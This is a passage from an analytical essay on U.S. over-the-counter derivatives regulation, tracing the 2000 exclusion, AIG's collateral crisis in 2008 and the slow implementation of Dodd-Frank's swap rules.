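In November 1999, Born's successor, William Rainer, joined Greenspan, Levitt and Summers, who was now Treasury secretary, in making unanimous recommendations. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found "no compelling evidence of problems" with privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulating them under the act. The group cited the sophistication of the parties and the fact that most dealers were banks or affiliates of firms that some federal agency already oversaw. It added that swaps were hard to manipulate because they generally settled in cash against prices from very large markets, and that other markets did not depend on swaps for their prices.

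These arguments are strong against the traditional reasons for regulating futures, which are fraud against small customers and price manipulation, but much weaker against the GAO's concern. A sophisticated company can fully understand its own contract and still not know how much its bank has promised to everyone else. "Most dealers" also left out some that later mattered a great deal, such as the insurer AIG's derivatives business.

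The Working Group tried to reduce the risk of one failure spreading. It wanted Congress to remove the legal obstacles to clearinghouses for swaps and to require a federal or approved foreign regulator to oversee any that opened, but it did not propose requiring anyone to use one. It also repeated its call for closer scrutiny of securities firms' unregulated affiliates, first made in its study of Long-Term Capital Management. Greenspan declined to endorse even that, although he deferred to the agencies that supervised those firms.

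The group left room for later regulation, and its members promised to keep monitoring the market. They did not say what finding would lead them to act, except that electronic trading systems might need some rules if other markets began to rely on the systems' prices. John Williams (1999) noted in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, a memo to a colleague at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that the question of who would regulate the market if the need arose was "left open".

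Congress mostly followed the plan. Three House committees worked on a bill, and the full House passed a version in October 2000, but the full Senate never voted on its counterpart. Negotiators introduced a new text on December 14, and Congress included it in a spending bill that President Clinton signed on December 21.

The new law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), covered more than swaps. Its "excluded" commodities included interest rates, currencies, securities and any "credit risk or measure", which covered credit default swaps. They also included almost any event that had financial consequences and was outside the parties' control. Its "exempt" commodities were all those that were neither excluded nor agricultural, including energy and metals. In 1974 Congress had put new kinds of futures under the CFTC unless somebody exempted them,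 but under the new law a new kind of contract between eligible parties would usually start outside most of the rules.

In at least two places, the act went further than the Working Group had advised. The group had suggested considering a minimum of $25 million in investments for individuals, but Congress set the threshold at more than $10 million in assets, or more than $5 million if the contract was a hedge. The more important difference concerned energy and metals. The group had unanimously opposed a blanket exclusion for physical commodities in limited supply, because traders had tried several times to corner metals markets and because buyers of physical goods often relied on futures prices. It wanted the CFTC to keep deciding case by case. Congress kept the strict rule for farm products only and wrote the lighter treatment of energy and metals into the statute, which later became notorious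 because of the energy company Enron.

The act also overrode state laws against gambling and bucket shops. A bucket shop took customers' bets on the price of a stock or commodity without buying or selling it, and many states had banned the practice. A court could see a swap as a similar bet, because each side promises to pay the other depending on how a price or rate moves. The 1992 law had already protected swaps that met the CFTC's conditions from these state laws, and the new act extended that protection to contracts the CFTC no longer oversaw. Michael Greenberger, who had run the CFTC's trading division under Born, later wrote that "almost no law applied to this market". That is somewhat exaggerated, because bank regulators still supervised banks that dealt in swaps, but no agency now had the job of overseeing the whole market.

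Congress set no end date for the exclusion, but the same act renewed the CFTC's authority to operate for five years. That authority lapses unless Congress renews it.

### How much of this was about novelty

Officials sometimes argued that the market was too new to regulate. In 1992 David Mullins, the Federal Reserve's vice chair and later a partner in Long-Term Capital Management, said he was not impressed by the ability of regulators and Congress to design the best rules for "new and evolving financial markets". The President's Working Group made the same argument about electronic trading systems, which it thought should grow without "a new anticipatory statutory structure" that might not suit them. But its members claimed to know enough about ordinary swaps to say that regulation was unnecessary. Born, by contrast, stressed how little anyone knew and concluded that the government should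 ask questions.

Legal certainty was a much more important reason, and Congress did have to address it, but it doesn't explain why Congress removed most of the oversight. Congress could have left the CFTC's authority alone and declared that nobody may escape a losing swap by arguing that it broke the Commodity Exchange Act. The Working Group recommended such a rule in addition to the exclusion, and the 2000 act has a section on enforcing contracts between eligible parties. Britain's Financial Services Act of 1986 had already made financial derivatives enforceable while keeping rules against fraud and manipulation, with industry bodies doing much of the regulating.

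The Working Group also feared that legal doubts would drive business offshore, most obviously to London. The threat was credible because the industry's standard contract already let the parties choose English or New York law. There is less evidence that anybody acted on it. Born said in 1998 that nobody had given the CFTC proof that business was leaving. Lockwood notes that some of the movement in the 1980s was in the other direction, as derivatives teams in London expanded into the United States after finding that American law did not forbid the business.

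Trust in sophisticated parties shaped the rules from the Treasury Amendment to the asset tests of 2000, and it probably did more than anything else to make the exclusion seem safe. Clinton later said he had been wrong to accept this reasoning, because a small number of investors could put so much money into derivatives that their losses would hurt everyone else.

Rivalry between agencies also mattered, especially in 1998. According to Born, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had testified that the CFTC should lose its authority over these derivatives and that they should divide it among themselves. The SEC was then writing its own rules for derivatives dealers, and H.R. 4062 would have let it proceed. Williams wrote that by 1999 the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences. The final law benefited most of them. The CFTC got clearer power over currency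 dealers who sold to the public, and it shared authority with the SEC over newly legal futures on single stocks.

The futures exchanges had complained in *CME, CBOT, NYMEX Respond To Report Of President's Working Group* (1999) that the plan was not even-handed, and Congress loosened their rules as well. Few organized groups then had a reason to oppose the bill. Rubin told investigators in 2010 that he had agreed with Born but that the financial industry's opposition to regulation had been "insurmountable". He had reason to say so after the crisis, and he had signed the statement against her, but his account fits the story of the bankers in Summers's office.

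Lockwood offers a different kind of explanation, arguing that officials changed their minds about what derivatives were. In the early 1990s many saw them as a possible source of financial collapse, but by the end of the decade most saw them as a tool that spread risk efficiently and made markets work better. She traces the change through speeches, testimony and official reports, and notes that these show how officials justified their decisions, not what they privately believed. Her account helps explain why the losses of the 1990s had so little effect. Once officials thought of derivatives as a way to manage risk, they could blame each disaster on misuse.

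Her sources also show officials treating the market's size as a reason to leave it alone. In 1991 Mary Schapiro, then an SEC commissioner, said that "with or without their drawbacks, the market exists and it is growing", and that trying to stop it would probably be counterproductive. In 1999 the Working Group put the market at $80 trillion in notional amount and argued that a market so large and important to the economy could not be left in legal doubt.

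## How the excluded derivatives market grew and where its risk collected

In December 2000, when President Clinton signed the act that excluded most over-the-counter derivatives, the contracts outstanding worldwide had a total notional amount of about $95 trillion. By mid-2008 the total was about $672 trillion, seven times as much. These figures come from dealer surveys by the Bank for International Settlements. Its report *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008) gave a slightly higher first estimate for mid-2008, $683.7 trillion.

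Notional amounts greatly overstate what anyone stood to lose. A better measure is gross market value, the cost of replacing every contract at current prices. According to *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout 2011), it rose from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion over the same years. It grew nearly as fast as the notional amount and was about 3% of it at both dates.

Part of the gap comes from the way dealers work. René Stulz's *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (2009) gives the example of a hedge fund that buys $10 million of protection against a bank's default. The dealer that sells it doesn't want the risk, so it buys the same protection from a second dealer. The second dealer buys from a third, which buys from another hedge fund willing to bear the risk. The four contracts have a total notional amount of $40 million, though only $10 million of risk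 has changed hands. Each dealer is owed exactly what it owes, so the chain is harmless as long as everyone pays. If one dealer fails, the firms on either side of it lose contracts they were relying on.

Credit default swaps grew fastest, from $180 billion in 1998, by one estimate, to $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 and $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007, when they were still only about a tenth of the whole market. The Bank for International Settlements had no figures on them before the end of 2004, roughly ten years after the first swap, because nobody kept an official record of the contracts.

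Notional amounts could also move in the opposite direction from risk. In the second half of 2008, the notional total fell for the first time since the surveys began, partly because dealers canceled contracts that offset each other. Over the same six months, gross market value rose by two-thirds to $33.9 trillion, according to the bank's *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2008*.

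### What drove the growth

Lynn Stout, a law professor who had warned about derivatives in the 1990s, treats the growth after 2000 as evidence that the act let speculators in. She argues that companies hedging a real risk already had lawful ways to do it, so legal certainty mattered most to people who wanted to bet. But the market was growing at least as fast before the act. Lincoln reports that it tripled between 1994 and 1997, or about 44% a year. From the end of 2000 to mid-2008 it grew by about 30% a year. The figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the act set off the boom. Stout also acknowledges that most of the market in 1999 was interest-rate swaps and other financial contracts that were already exempt.

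The act probably mattered more for credit default swaps. Before 2000, swaps on companies' debts depended on the CFTC's weak policy statement of 1989, and a court might have declared them void. Banks would have been very unlikely to rely on tens of trillions of dollars' worth of protection with that legal risk.

Even so, much of the demand came from rules unrelated to the act. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Banks find capital expensive, and in some countries they could hold less of it against an asset if they bought a credit default swap on that asset. The insurer AIG, which became the best-known seller, had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson 2015) shows that $379 billion of this, or 72%, was for what AIG called "regulatory capital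 relief rather than risk mitigation", mainly for European banks. AIG expected those banks to cancel the swaps once new international capital rules took effect.

The more dangerous demand came from the credit boom. Banks pooled mortgage bonds and other debts into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and sold slices of each pool. Losses hit the lowest slices first and the highest last, so rating agencies often gave the highest slices their top grade, AAA, even when many of the underlying loans were subprime mortgages, made to borrowers with poor credit. Investors eventually wanted more exposure to subprime mortgages than the existing mortgages could provide, so banks built synthetic CDOs out of credit default swaps instead of actual loans.

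The swaps also contributed to the boom. Lincoln argues that investors bought CDOs more freely because they thought swaps would protect them, and that this encouraged lenders to lower their standards. The effect could have been large, since a bank that had insured the top slice of a CDO had less reason to check what was in it.

Bankruptcy law gave derivatives a further advantage. When a company goes bankrupt, a court normally stops its creditors from seizing what they are owed while it sorts out their claims. Derivatives are exempt, so a firm that traded them with the bankrupt company can keep the collateral it already holds. The exemption makes a derivative safer than an ordinary loan to the same company, and it probably made buyers less careful about whom they dealt with. It also gives them a reason to demand collateral quickly when the other side looks weak. It is unclear how much of the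 market's growth the exemption caused, but the exemption would have existed without the 2000 act.

### Enron

The first big failure came within a year of the act, when Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had traded contracts on gas, electricity and oil prices, many of them through its own website, EnronOnline. Because the act treated energy more lightly, the site did not count as an exchange under CFTC supervision, and critics called the provision the "Enron loophole".

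Stout argues that Enron's managers committed accounting fraud to hide huge losses on energy derivatives, and that the act made those losses possible. The dates fit poorly with this. The CFTC had exempted energy contracts in 1993, and Enron had opened EnronOnline in late 1999. California's electricity prices, which Enron's traders helped push up, began to soar in the summer of 2000, about half a year before the act. Enron also hid debts and bad investments in other businesses, which it could have done under any derivatives law.

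The exclusion kept the CFTC from supervising EnronOnline during the company's last year. Enron was the buyer or seller in every trade on the site, so its customers depended on Enron to pay and had no clearinghouse to protect them. This was an early sign of the danger the GAO had described in 1994, that much of the market might depend on one firm. But Enron's failure did not bring down the financial system, and people remembered it mainly as an accounting scandal.

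### How AIG ran out of cash

A firm that sells credit default swaps can run out of money before anything it has insured defaults. Suppose a seller insures a $1 billion security for 0.12% a year, or $1.2 million. It posts no margin at the start but agrees to post collateral equal to any fall in the security's market price. If the price drops to 70 cents on the dollar, the seller must post $300 million, equal to 250 years of fees, even if the security is still paying interest on time.

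The seller will get the collateral back if the price recovers, so the $300 million is not necessarily a loss. But the seller needs the cash immediately, probably when many other firms need cash too.

A credit rating can make this worse. Suppose the seller doesn't have to cover the first 8% of any fall as long as it keeps a high rating. Its first collateral call is then $220 million instead of $300 million. If the rating agencies downgrade the seller because they think the call has weakened it, the other $80 million is due immediately, just as lenders are becoming reluctant to help.

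Initial margin would have made the risk harder to ignore. If the buyer had demanded 5%, the seller would have had to put up $50 million before earning its first $1.2 million.

AIG was in this position on a far larger scale. It was one of the world's biggest insurers, with about $1 trillion in assets, but a unit called AIG Financial Products sold the swaps. The capital-relief swaps lost only about 0.1% of their notional amount in 2008. The trouble came from a much smaller group of swaps on $78 billion of CDOs that mixed several kinds of debt, including subprime mortgages.

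AIG had insured only the top slices, and it used its models to estimate the chance of ever having to make a payment at 0.15%. Stulz thinks it was reasonable at the time to see little risk in securities with an AAA rating. Most people in the industry believed this, but a nationwide fall in house prices would hit all the pools at once, and AIG had not hedged against it. AIG kept the risk, unlike the dealers in Stulz's example, who passed on each risk they took.

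Some AIG executives were worried by 2005, and around the end of that year the unit decided to stop taking on more mortgage risk, but it completed deals already under way. One of them covered a CDO backed 93% by subprime assets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). Managers of some of the insured CDOs could also replace old mortgages with new ones, so AIG's risk could grow after it stopped selling. AIG had lost its own AAA rating by the time it stopped selling.

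Outsiders had little chance of noticing this risk. AIG's annual report for 2006 gave the total for its credit default swaps, $483.6 billion, but didn't break it down. McDonald and Paulson counted the abbreviation "CDO" twice in that report and 93 times in the next one. They point out that selling a credit default swap has the same economic effect as borrowing money to buy the security it insures. On that basis, AIG's assets at the end of 2007 were more than 16 times its shareholders' equity, rather than the 11 times shown on its balance sheet.

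The collateral calls began in July 2007, when the investment bank Goldman Sachs asked AIG for almost $2 billion. The two firms argued for months about the right amount, because the CDOs rarely traded and had no reliable price. Other buyers also demanded collateral. On September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled buyers to more collateral under many of the contracts.

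| Date in 2008 | Collateral buyers had demanded ($ billion) | Collateral AIG had posted ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| September 16 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

McDonald and Paulson's figures cover the swaps on mixed CDOs. AIG had paid out nearly $19 billion before the downgrade, so it was short of cash well before the last weekend.

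AIG was also facing a run on its securities lending business, which had nothing to do with derivatives. Its life insurance companies lent out their bonds in exchange for cash, which they had to return when the borrowers gave the bonds back. Firms usually keep such cash in safe, short-term investments, but AIG put 65% of it into securities backed by mortgages and other consumer or property loans. When borrowers lost confidence and wanted their cash back, AIG could not sell those securities at an acceptable price. It paid out $5.2 billion on September 15 alone, and the business lost about $21 billion over the year.

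It is hard to blame the exclusion alone, because AIG also lost money on lending by its life insurers, which state regulators supervised throughout. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that AIG's difficulties came mainly from collateral calls on its derivatives. Hester Peirce argues in a Mercatus Center study that the usual account neglects the lending losses. McDonald and Paulson find that the losses from derivatives and lending were similar in size, which supports Peirce on this point.

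The Federal Reserve began the rescue on September 16, and the government took a stake of about 80% in AIG. The available help eventually reached $182.3 billion. At least $58 billion went to problems from the lending business. AIG posted about $17.7 billion more in collateral on the swaps after the rescue began. A company set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid $26.8 billion for the insured CDOs so that AIG could end the contracts.

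That company bought the CDOs at about 47% of their face value. By October 2014, write-downs on them had reached 12% of the original amount, with more still possible. Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG's swaps unit, had called the securities "money good", meaning they would pay in full. The write-downs proved him wrong, but losses to that point were much smaller than the 2008 prices had implied. As in the worked example, AIG had to find cash based on the securities' market price, regardless of what they might eventually pay.

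### Who owed whom in September 2008

Officials knew quite a lot about AIG's weaknesses before the rescue. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, an internal assessment about a month earlier listed AIG's losses on securities lending, its collateral calls and the contracts that would require more collateral after a downgrade. The commission also found that supervisors had recognized years before that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but had reacted weakly. Officials did not know how AIG's failure would affect everyone else.

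McDonald and Paulson later worked out part of the answer from documents the commission had published. On September 16, AIG owed $11.4 billion in collateral, $10 billion of it to six banks. The French bank Société Générale would have had the largest loss relative to its equity, at 7.6%. All six banks could have survived the direct losses. But if they had sold assets to restore their earlier ratio of equity to assets, they would have had to sell $312 billion worth in a market with few buyers. They would also have lost their protection against further falls in the value of the CDOs.

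In September 2008 nobody had this list. Even with it, an official could not have calculated the final losses, because some buyers had insured themselves against AIG's failure. Goldman Sachs told a government inspector it had done this. Its real exposure depended on who had sold it that protection and whether they could pay, and those sellers might have had hedges of their own.

One unknown when Lehman Brothers failed was who had sold swaps that protected against its default. Estimates of the notional amount of those swaps ranged from $72 billion to $400 billion. Sellers had to pay 91.375 cents on the dollar, so the gross bill was between about $66 billion and $365 billion. Net payments through the industry's central registry came to only $5.2 billion, because many firms had both bought and sold protection. This reassuring result came weeks after the bankruptcy, and until then banks had to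 guess which of their trading partners were about to face a huge bill.

The second unknown was what would happen to the contracts in which Lehman itself was the buyer or seller. Lehman was a large dealer, and every firm that had hedged with it now had to replace the hedge while other dealers were reluctant to trade. Customers' collateral can also be hard to recover, Stulz notes, because a failing dealer may have used it to borrow money for itself. According to a study for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the liquidation of Lehman's derivatives did not disrupt markets. That may be right, but it is little evidence of how frightened people were while they waited for the liquidation.

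Poor record-keeping made matters worse. In 2004 the two sides of a credit derivative took an average of 25 days to confirm its terms. The New York Fed pushed dealers to fix this and had considerable success without any new legal power. But after JPMorgan Chase bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it found many unconfirmed credit default swaps there. A regulator who had demanded a complete list of a firm's contracts might have received one with mistakes.

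Martens and Martens (2024) quote the commission's conclusion that millions of contracts between major institutions, "unseen and unknown in this unregulated market", had added to the panic. Stulz, who is much more sympathetic to derivatives, also thinks regulators understood dealers' exposures too poorly in 2008. He treats public disclosure of every trade, which might discourage useful business, as a separate question. Regulators could have had the information without publishing it. Born had asked about reporting by dealers in her 1998 release, but the exclusion ended the CFTC's chance to require it.

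### Did the exclusion cause the crisis?

The commission split when it reported in January 2011. Its majority traced the crisis to a housing bubble fed by easy credit, weak regulation and bad mortgages, and concluded that derivatives had magnified the losses. The majority also found that deregulation had removed capital and margin requirements that would have made AIG's failure less likely (Insurance Journal, 2011). It blamed AIG for locating much of the business in London and for choosing a weak federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which did not understand that it was responsible for overseeing the swaps unit.

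Three of the four dissenters rejected any single-cause explanation. Their *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey 2011) lists unregulated derivatives among such explanations, along with housing policy, monetary policy and greed. The fourth, Peter Wallison, put most of the blame on government housing policy. According to Institutional Economics' *Credit Default Swap Myths*, he has also argued that credit default swaps can't explain the rescue of Bear Stearns, because if they did, the government would have rescued Lehman too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because officials may have misjudged what Lehman's failure would do, and a day after it they decided they could not let AIG fail.

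Stout goes much further than the majority, calling the 2000 act both necessary and sufficient to explain the crisis. Her best argument is that derivatives increased the possible losses by letting investors place many bets on the same mortgages. American subprime mortgages were worth about $1.3 trillion in 2007, so without those bets, losses could not have exceeded that amount even if every mortgage had become worthless. Stout also cites Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, as proof that speculation in derivatives can threaten the financial system even without bad mortgages.

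The first argument is flawed because every loss on a derivative is somebody else's gain, so extra bets don't destroy extra wealth the way a worthless mortgage does. They can still do great damage if the losers are large, heavily indebted firms that everyone else depends on, as AIG was. But that damage depends on who held the losing bets, which the total notional amount doesn't show. Stout's second argument counts against her claim about the act, because Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble two years before Congress passed it. The fund is better evidence for her broader view that the loosening of the rules since 1989 was dangerous.

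She also attributes the failures of Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Lehman largely to derivatives. Stulz disagrees about Bear Stearns and Lehman, which he says failed because investors feared that their assets were worth less than their debts. He does not think derivatives directly caused either failure. The Cato study similarly finds that, in the crisis as a whole, synthetic CDOs caused losses that were small compared with losses on ordinary assets.

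Stulz argues that credit default swaps mostly worked. The market stayed fairly active for the first year of the crisis, the swaps on Lehman settled smoothly, and some banks lost less on mortgages because they had hedged. He argues that AIG could have suffered the same losses by borrowing money to buy the same CDOs. He doubts that a clearinghouse would have helped, because AIG's swaps were too specialized for one to accept. The largest American futures clearinghouse also had only $64 billion to cope with failures, much less than the government eventually made available to AIG.

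He is persuasive about the swaps on Lehman, but they settled in October 2008, after the government had rescued AIG and Congress had authorized $700 billion to support the financial system. Their settlement therefore doesn't show how well the market would have worked if several big sellers had been failing at once.

The comparison with borrowing is less convincing, although AIG did lose as much in its lending business, where it invested other people's cash. To buy $78 billion of CDOs with borrowed money, AIG would have needed willing lenders, and the debt would have appeared on its balance sheet. Swaps let it take the same risk without raising any cash, and hardly anyone outside the company knew about it.

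Some officials who had supported the exclusion later changed their minds. Greenspan told Congress in 2008 that he had been "partially" wrong about derivatives. Summers said that by 2008 the rules on them were "manifestly inadequate", though he also said he could not have foreseen how the market would change. Lincoln takes such admissions as a sign that few dispute the cause, which is plainly too strong. In 2010 the chairman of the CFTC, who was asking for new powers over derivatives at the time, told the commission that they had "played a central role" in a crisis with many causes.

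The evidence supports a position between Stout's and Stulz's, and closer to the commission majority's. The exclusion helped AIG sell protection on a huge scale without margin or reserves, and it left no agency responsible for finding out how much the big firms owed one another. Both probably made the panic worse and the rescue harder to avoid. But the exclusion did not create the housing bubble, and most of the losses would have occurred without it.

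Even that depends on what would have happened without the act. If Congress had done nothing in 2000, the CFTC's 1993 exemption would have remained, and it didn't require margin or clearing either. AIG might still have run its swaps from London, under the same weak supervisor. Treating the swaps as insurance would have subjected them to state reserve requirements, but those didn't guarantee safety. Ambac and MBIA, two state-regulated bond insurers, were among the biggest losers on CDOs.

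So the act took away the CFTC's power to write rules that could have stopped AIG, not existing rules that would clearly have done so. Born's successors might never have used that power, given how the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had treated her. But they would have had almost eight years to change their minds, and credit default swaps grew ninefold in three of those years, from the end of 2004 to the end of 2007.

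## How derivatives were brought back under regulation after 2008

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, 22 months after the rescue of AIG. Its Title VII ended most of the exclusion that Congress had enacted in 2000. The earlier law had exempted contracts on almost any event with financial consequences, and Title VII uses very similar words to regulate them. According to a joint CFTC and SEC notice in the Federal Register (2026), the definition of a swap now includes any contract with a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A new kind of contract is therefore regulated unless an exception covers it.

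Congress gave the CFTC authority over most swaps. It gave the SEC authority over "security-based swaps", which depend on a single security or loan, or on an index of only a few securities.

### The four tools of Title VII

Central clearing puts a clearinghouse between the two sides of a swap, as on a futures exchange. The clearinghouse takes initial margin from both sides, then reprices the contract every day and collects cash from whichever side has lost money. Everyone uses the clearinghouse's price, which would have prevented the kind of argument that AIG and Goldman Sachs had for months. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives* explains that the CFTC or the SEC decides which swaps firms must clear, after considering how actively they trade and whether reliable prices exist. Firms must generally trade those swaps on an exchange or a similar electronic platform, where customers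 can compare quotes.

Trade reporting was introduced because officials had not known who owed whom. Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act requires firms to report every swap to a data repository, whether or not they clear it. The public can see prices and volumes, and regulators can also see the names of the parties.

Dealer registration gave the agencies authority over the firms themselves, including their records and their conduct toward customers. Congress added a second category, "major swap participants", for firms that are not dealers but have large positions. One test for this category multiplies a firm's notional amount by a risk factor, and a firm meets it if the result is above $2 billion for credit derivatives. AIG had $527 billion of credit default swaps, so a risk factor of only 0.4% would have put it over that threshold. A second test, based on what a firm currently owes without collateral,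 would probably have missed AIG until 2007, when the prices of its CDOs began to fall.

Margin and capital rules cover uncleared swaps. The Congressional Research Service argues that with mandatory clearing and margin, AIG would more likely have run out of money long before its position grew so large. This is plausible, but if Stulz is right that AIG's swaps were too specialized to clear, the argument depends mostly on margin rules for uncleared trades, which took the longest to put in place.

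### Twelve years to pass a law and twelve to carry it out

Congress gave the agencies 360 days to write most of the rules, which meant July 2011. They missed that date by a wide margin.

| Date | Step | Years since the 1998 warning | Years since the 2010 law |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 1998 | The CFTC publishes its questions about swaps | 0 | |
| December 2000 | Congress excludes most over-the-counter derivatives | 2.6 | |
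| September 2008 | The government rescues AIG | 10.4 | |
| July 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act becomes law | 12.2 | 0 |
| January 2012 | The CFTC publishes its main reporting rules | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| May 2012 | The CFTC and SEC define who is a dealer | 14.0 | 1.8 |
| March 2013 | The CFTC's first clearing requirement takes effect | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| February 2014 | Firms must begin trading some swaps on platforms | 15.8 | 3.6 |
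| September 2016 | The largest firms begin posting initial margin on uncleared swaps | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| November 2021 | Dealers register with the SEC and start reporting to it | 23.5 | 11.3 |
| September 2022 | The last group of firms comes under the initial margin rules | 24.3 | 12.1 |

Implementing the law took almost exactly as long as getting from the first warning to its passage. But most of the market was covered sooner than the total suggests. The CFTC had clearing, reporting and platform trading working in under four years. The margin rules started with the largest firms and reached smaller ones in five further steps, so by late 2016 they covered the dealers whose failure would do the most damage.

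### Why it took so long

The division of the market between two agencies caused the longest delay. The SEC published its registration rule for dealers in August 2015 but made the compliance date depend on other rules it had not finished. Dealers had to register with the SEC by November 1, 2021, almost nine years after they began registering with the CFTC.

The SEC's part of the market was much smaller, which may explain some of the lack of urgency, but that part had done the most damage. AIG's disastrous swaps were on individual CDOs, so the SEC would have regulated them under Title VII.

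The delay probably mattered in March 2021, when the private investment firm Archegos collapsed. It had used swaps to make huge bets on a few companies' shares, spread across several banks that couldn't see one another's trades. The banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. Reporting of such swaps to the SEC didn't begin until eight months later, so the SEC lacked data that might have alerted it to the danger.

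The boundary between the CFTC and the SEC still causes trouble. The CFTC regulates swaps on broad indexes and the SEC regulates swaps on narrow ones. An index can move from one category to the other when its membership changes, so the agencies had to write grace periods. ISDA and SIFMA (2026), the main trade groups for derivatives dealers and securities firms, complain that other countries regulate both kinds of swap under one framework.

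Firms could also move trades abroad. The G20 governments had tried to prevent this in 2009 by agreeing that all standard contracts should go through clearinghouses by the end of 2012, but countries wrote their rules at different speeds. Some American banks stopped guaranteeing the swaps of their foreign affiliates, which took many of those trades outside the CFTC's rules. On the day of the 2021 registration deadline, two SEC commissioners complained in a statement that the agency had weakened its rules in 2019. Among other changes, it had dropped limits on how much dealing a foreign firm could do through staff in the United States.

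Congress alone created one cross-border obstacle. Title VII required foreign regulators to promise to cover any resulting legal costs before they could get American swap data. Some could not, because their legal systems had no concept of such a promise. Congress removed the requirement in December 2015, more than five years after enacting it, after both the CFTC and the SEC had told it that the requirement was an obstacle.

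Existing contracts were another difficulty. Firms had to report their old swaps but did not have to clear them, and the margin rules covered only new trades. Stricter rules would have changed the price of deals both sides had already agreed to. But swaps can last for decades, so old contracts could remain exempt for a long time. At the end of 2025, interest-rate derivatives with a notional amount of $148 trillion had more than five years left to run, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026).

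A lawsuit stopped one rule completely. In November 2011 the CFTC set position limits, which cap how much of a market one trader can hold, on futures and swaps tied to 28 physical commodities, including crude oil and natural gas. ISDA and SIFMA sued two weeks later. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Vacates Position Limit Rules* (2012) reports that the court threw the rule out on September 28, 2012, two weeks before the first limits were due to start.

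According to the National Law Review's *DC District Court Rejects CFTC's Position Limits Rule*, the judge rejected the rule because the CFTC had not made the factual findings the law required, including whether limits were necessary. The judge did not object to the limits themselves. After several attempts, the CFTC adopted a replacement in October 2020, and its limits on swaps took effect in January 2023. The court caused the first part of that ten-year delay, but the CFTC was responsible for much of the rest.

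### What stayed out, and what Congress let out again

The largest exception is for foreign exchange. In a foreign-exchange swap, two parties trade currencies now and agree to trade them back later at a fixed rate. Title VII let the Treasury secretary exempt these swaps and the related forwards, and the secretary did so in November 2012. The Treasury argued that the contracts were mostly short-term and that the parties knew from the start what they would have to pay. It had asked for a similar exemption for currency dealers in 1974.

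The Bank for International Settlements' *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* put foreign-exchange forwards and swaps maturing within a year at $100 trillion in notional amount, about 12% of the whole derivatives market. Most of that is probably exempt. The short maturities reduce the risk of default, but they also mean that firms must keep renewing the contracts, and in late 2008 many foreign banks couldn't get dollars this way. At the peak, the Federal Reserve had to lend more than $500 billion to other central banks. Clearing would not have solved that problem, so the shortage is a weak argument against this exemption, but it does show that the market wasn't as safe as the Treasury suggested.

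Companies outside finance also won an exception from clearing. An airline that uses swaps to fix its fuel costs, for example, doesn't have to clear them. Such companies had argued that they could not afford to tie up cash as margin and would have to stop hedging if clearing were required. The agencies could extend the exception to banks with assets of $10 billion or less. In December 2015 Congress extended it to the separate treasury companies that some corporations use for their hedging.

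A firm also does not have to register if its dealing stays below a threshold. The CFTC and SEC set the CFTC's threshold at $8 billion a year in notional amount for a trial period, after which it could drop to $3 billion. In 2018 the CFTC made the $8 billion threshold permanent.

The clearest reversal was over the "swaps push-out" rule. Congress did not want the public support banks receive through deposit insurance and Federal Reserve loans to back risky derivatives, so Title VII required banks to move some of their swaps business into separate companies. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the rule's target as dealing that Congress did not regard as "bona fide hedging and traditional bank activities".

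The banks objected that splitting the business would be costly and would make it harder to offset one trade against another. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to repeal most of the rule. Congress passed the repeal in December 2014, about seven months before the largest banks would have had to comply. Banks still had to move only certain swaps tied to asset-backed securities. Congress put the repeal in a large spending law, as it did with the freeze on Born's rulemaking in 1998, the exclusion in 2000 and the exception for treasury companies in 2015. To vote against any of these provisions, members would have had to vote against funding the government.

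Unlike the exclusion of 2000, most of these exceptions still require trades to be reported to a repository or a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012) explains that this applies even to trades exempt from clearing. The requirement also covers foreign-exchange swaps. Regulators can therefore watch an exempt market grow, which they couldn't do with credit default swaps before 2008.

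### Results and costs

Clearinghouses handled about 15% of American swaps in 2007 and about 75% by 2016. At the end of 2025, clearinghouses were on one side of 78.8% of interest-rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps worldwide, measured by notional amount.

Those worldwide figures somewhat overstate how much is cleared, because cleared trades can count twice. When two dealers clear a $10 million swap, it becomes two $10 million swaps with the clearinghouse. ISDA adjusts for this and gets a minimum of 64.9% for interest-rate derivatives and 54% for credit default swaps. The true shares are probably higher, because many trades start at the clearinghouse and never exist as a single private contract. Even the minimums are far above the share that was cleared in the market AIG sold into.

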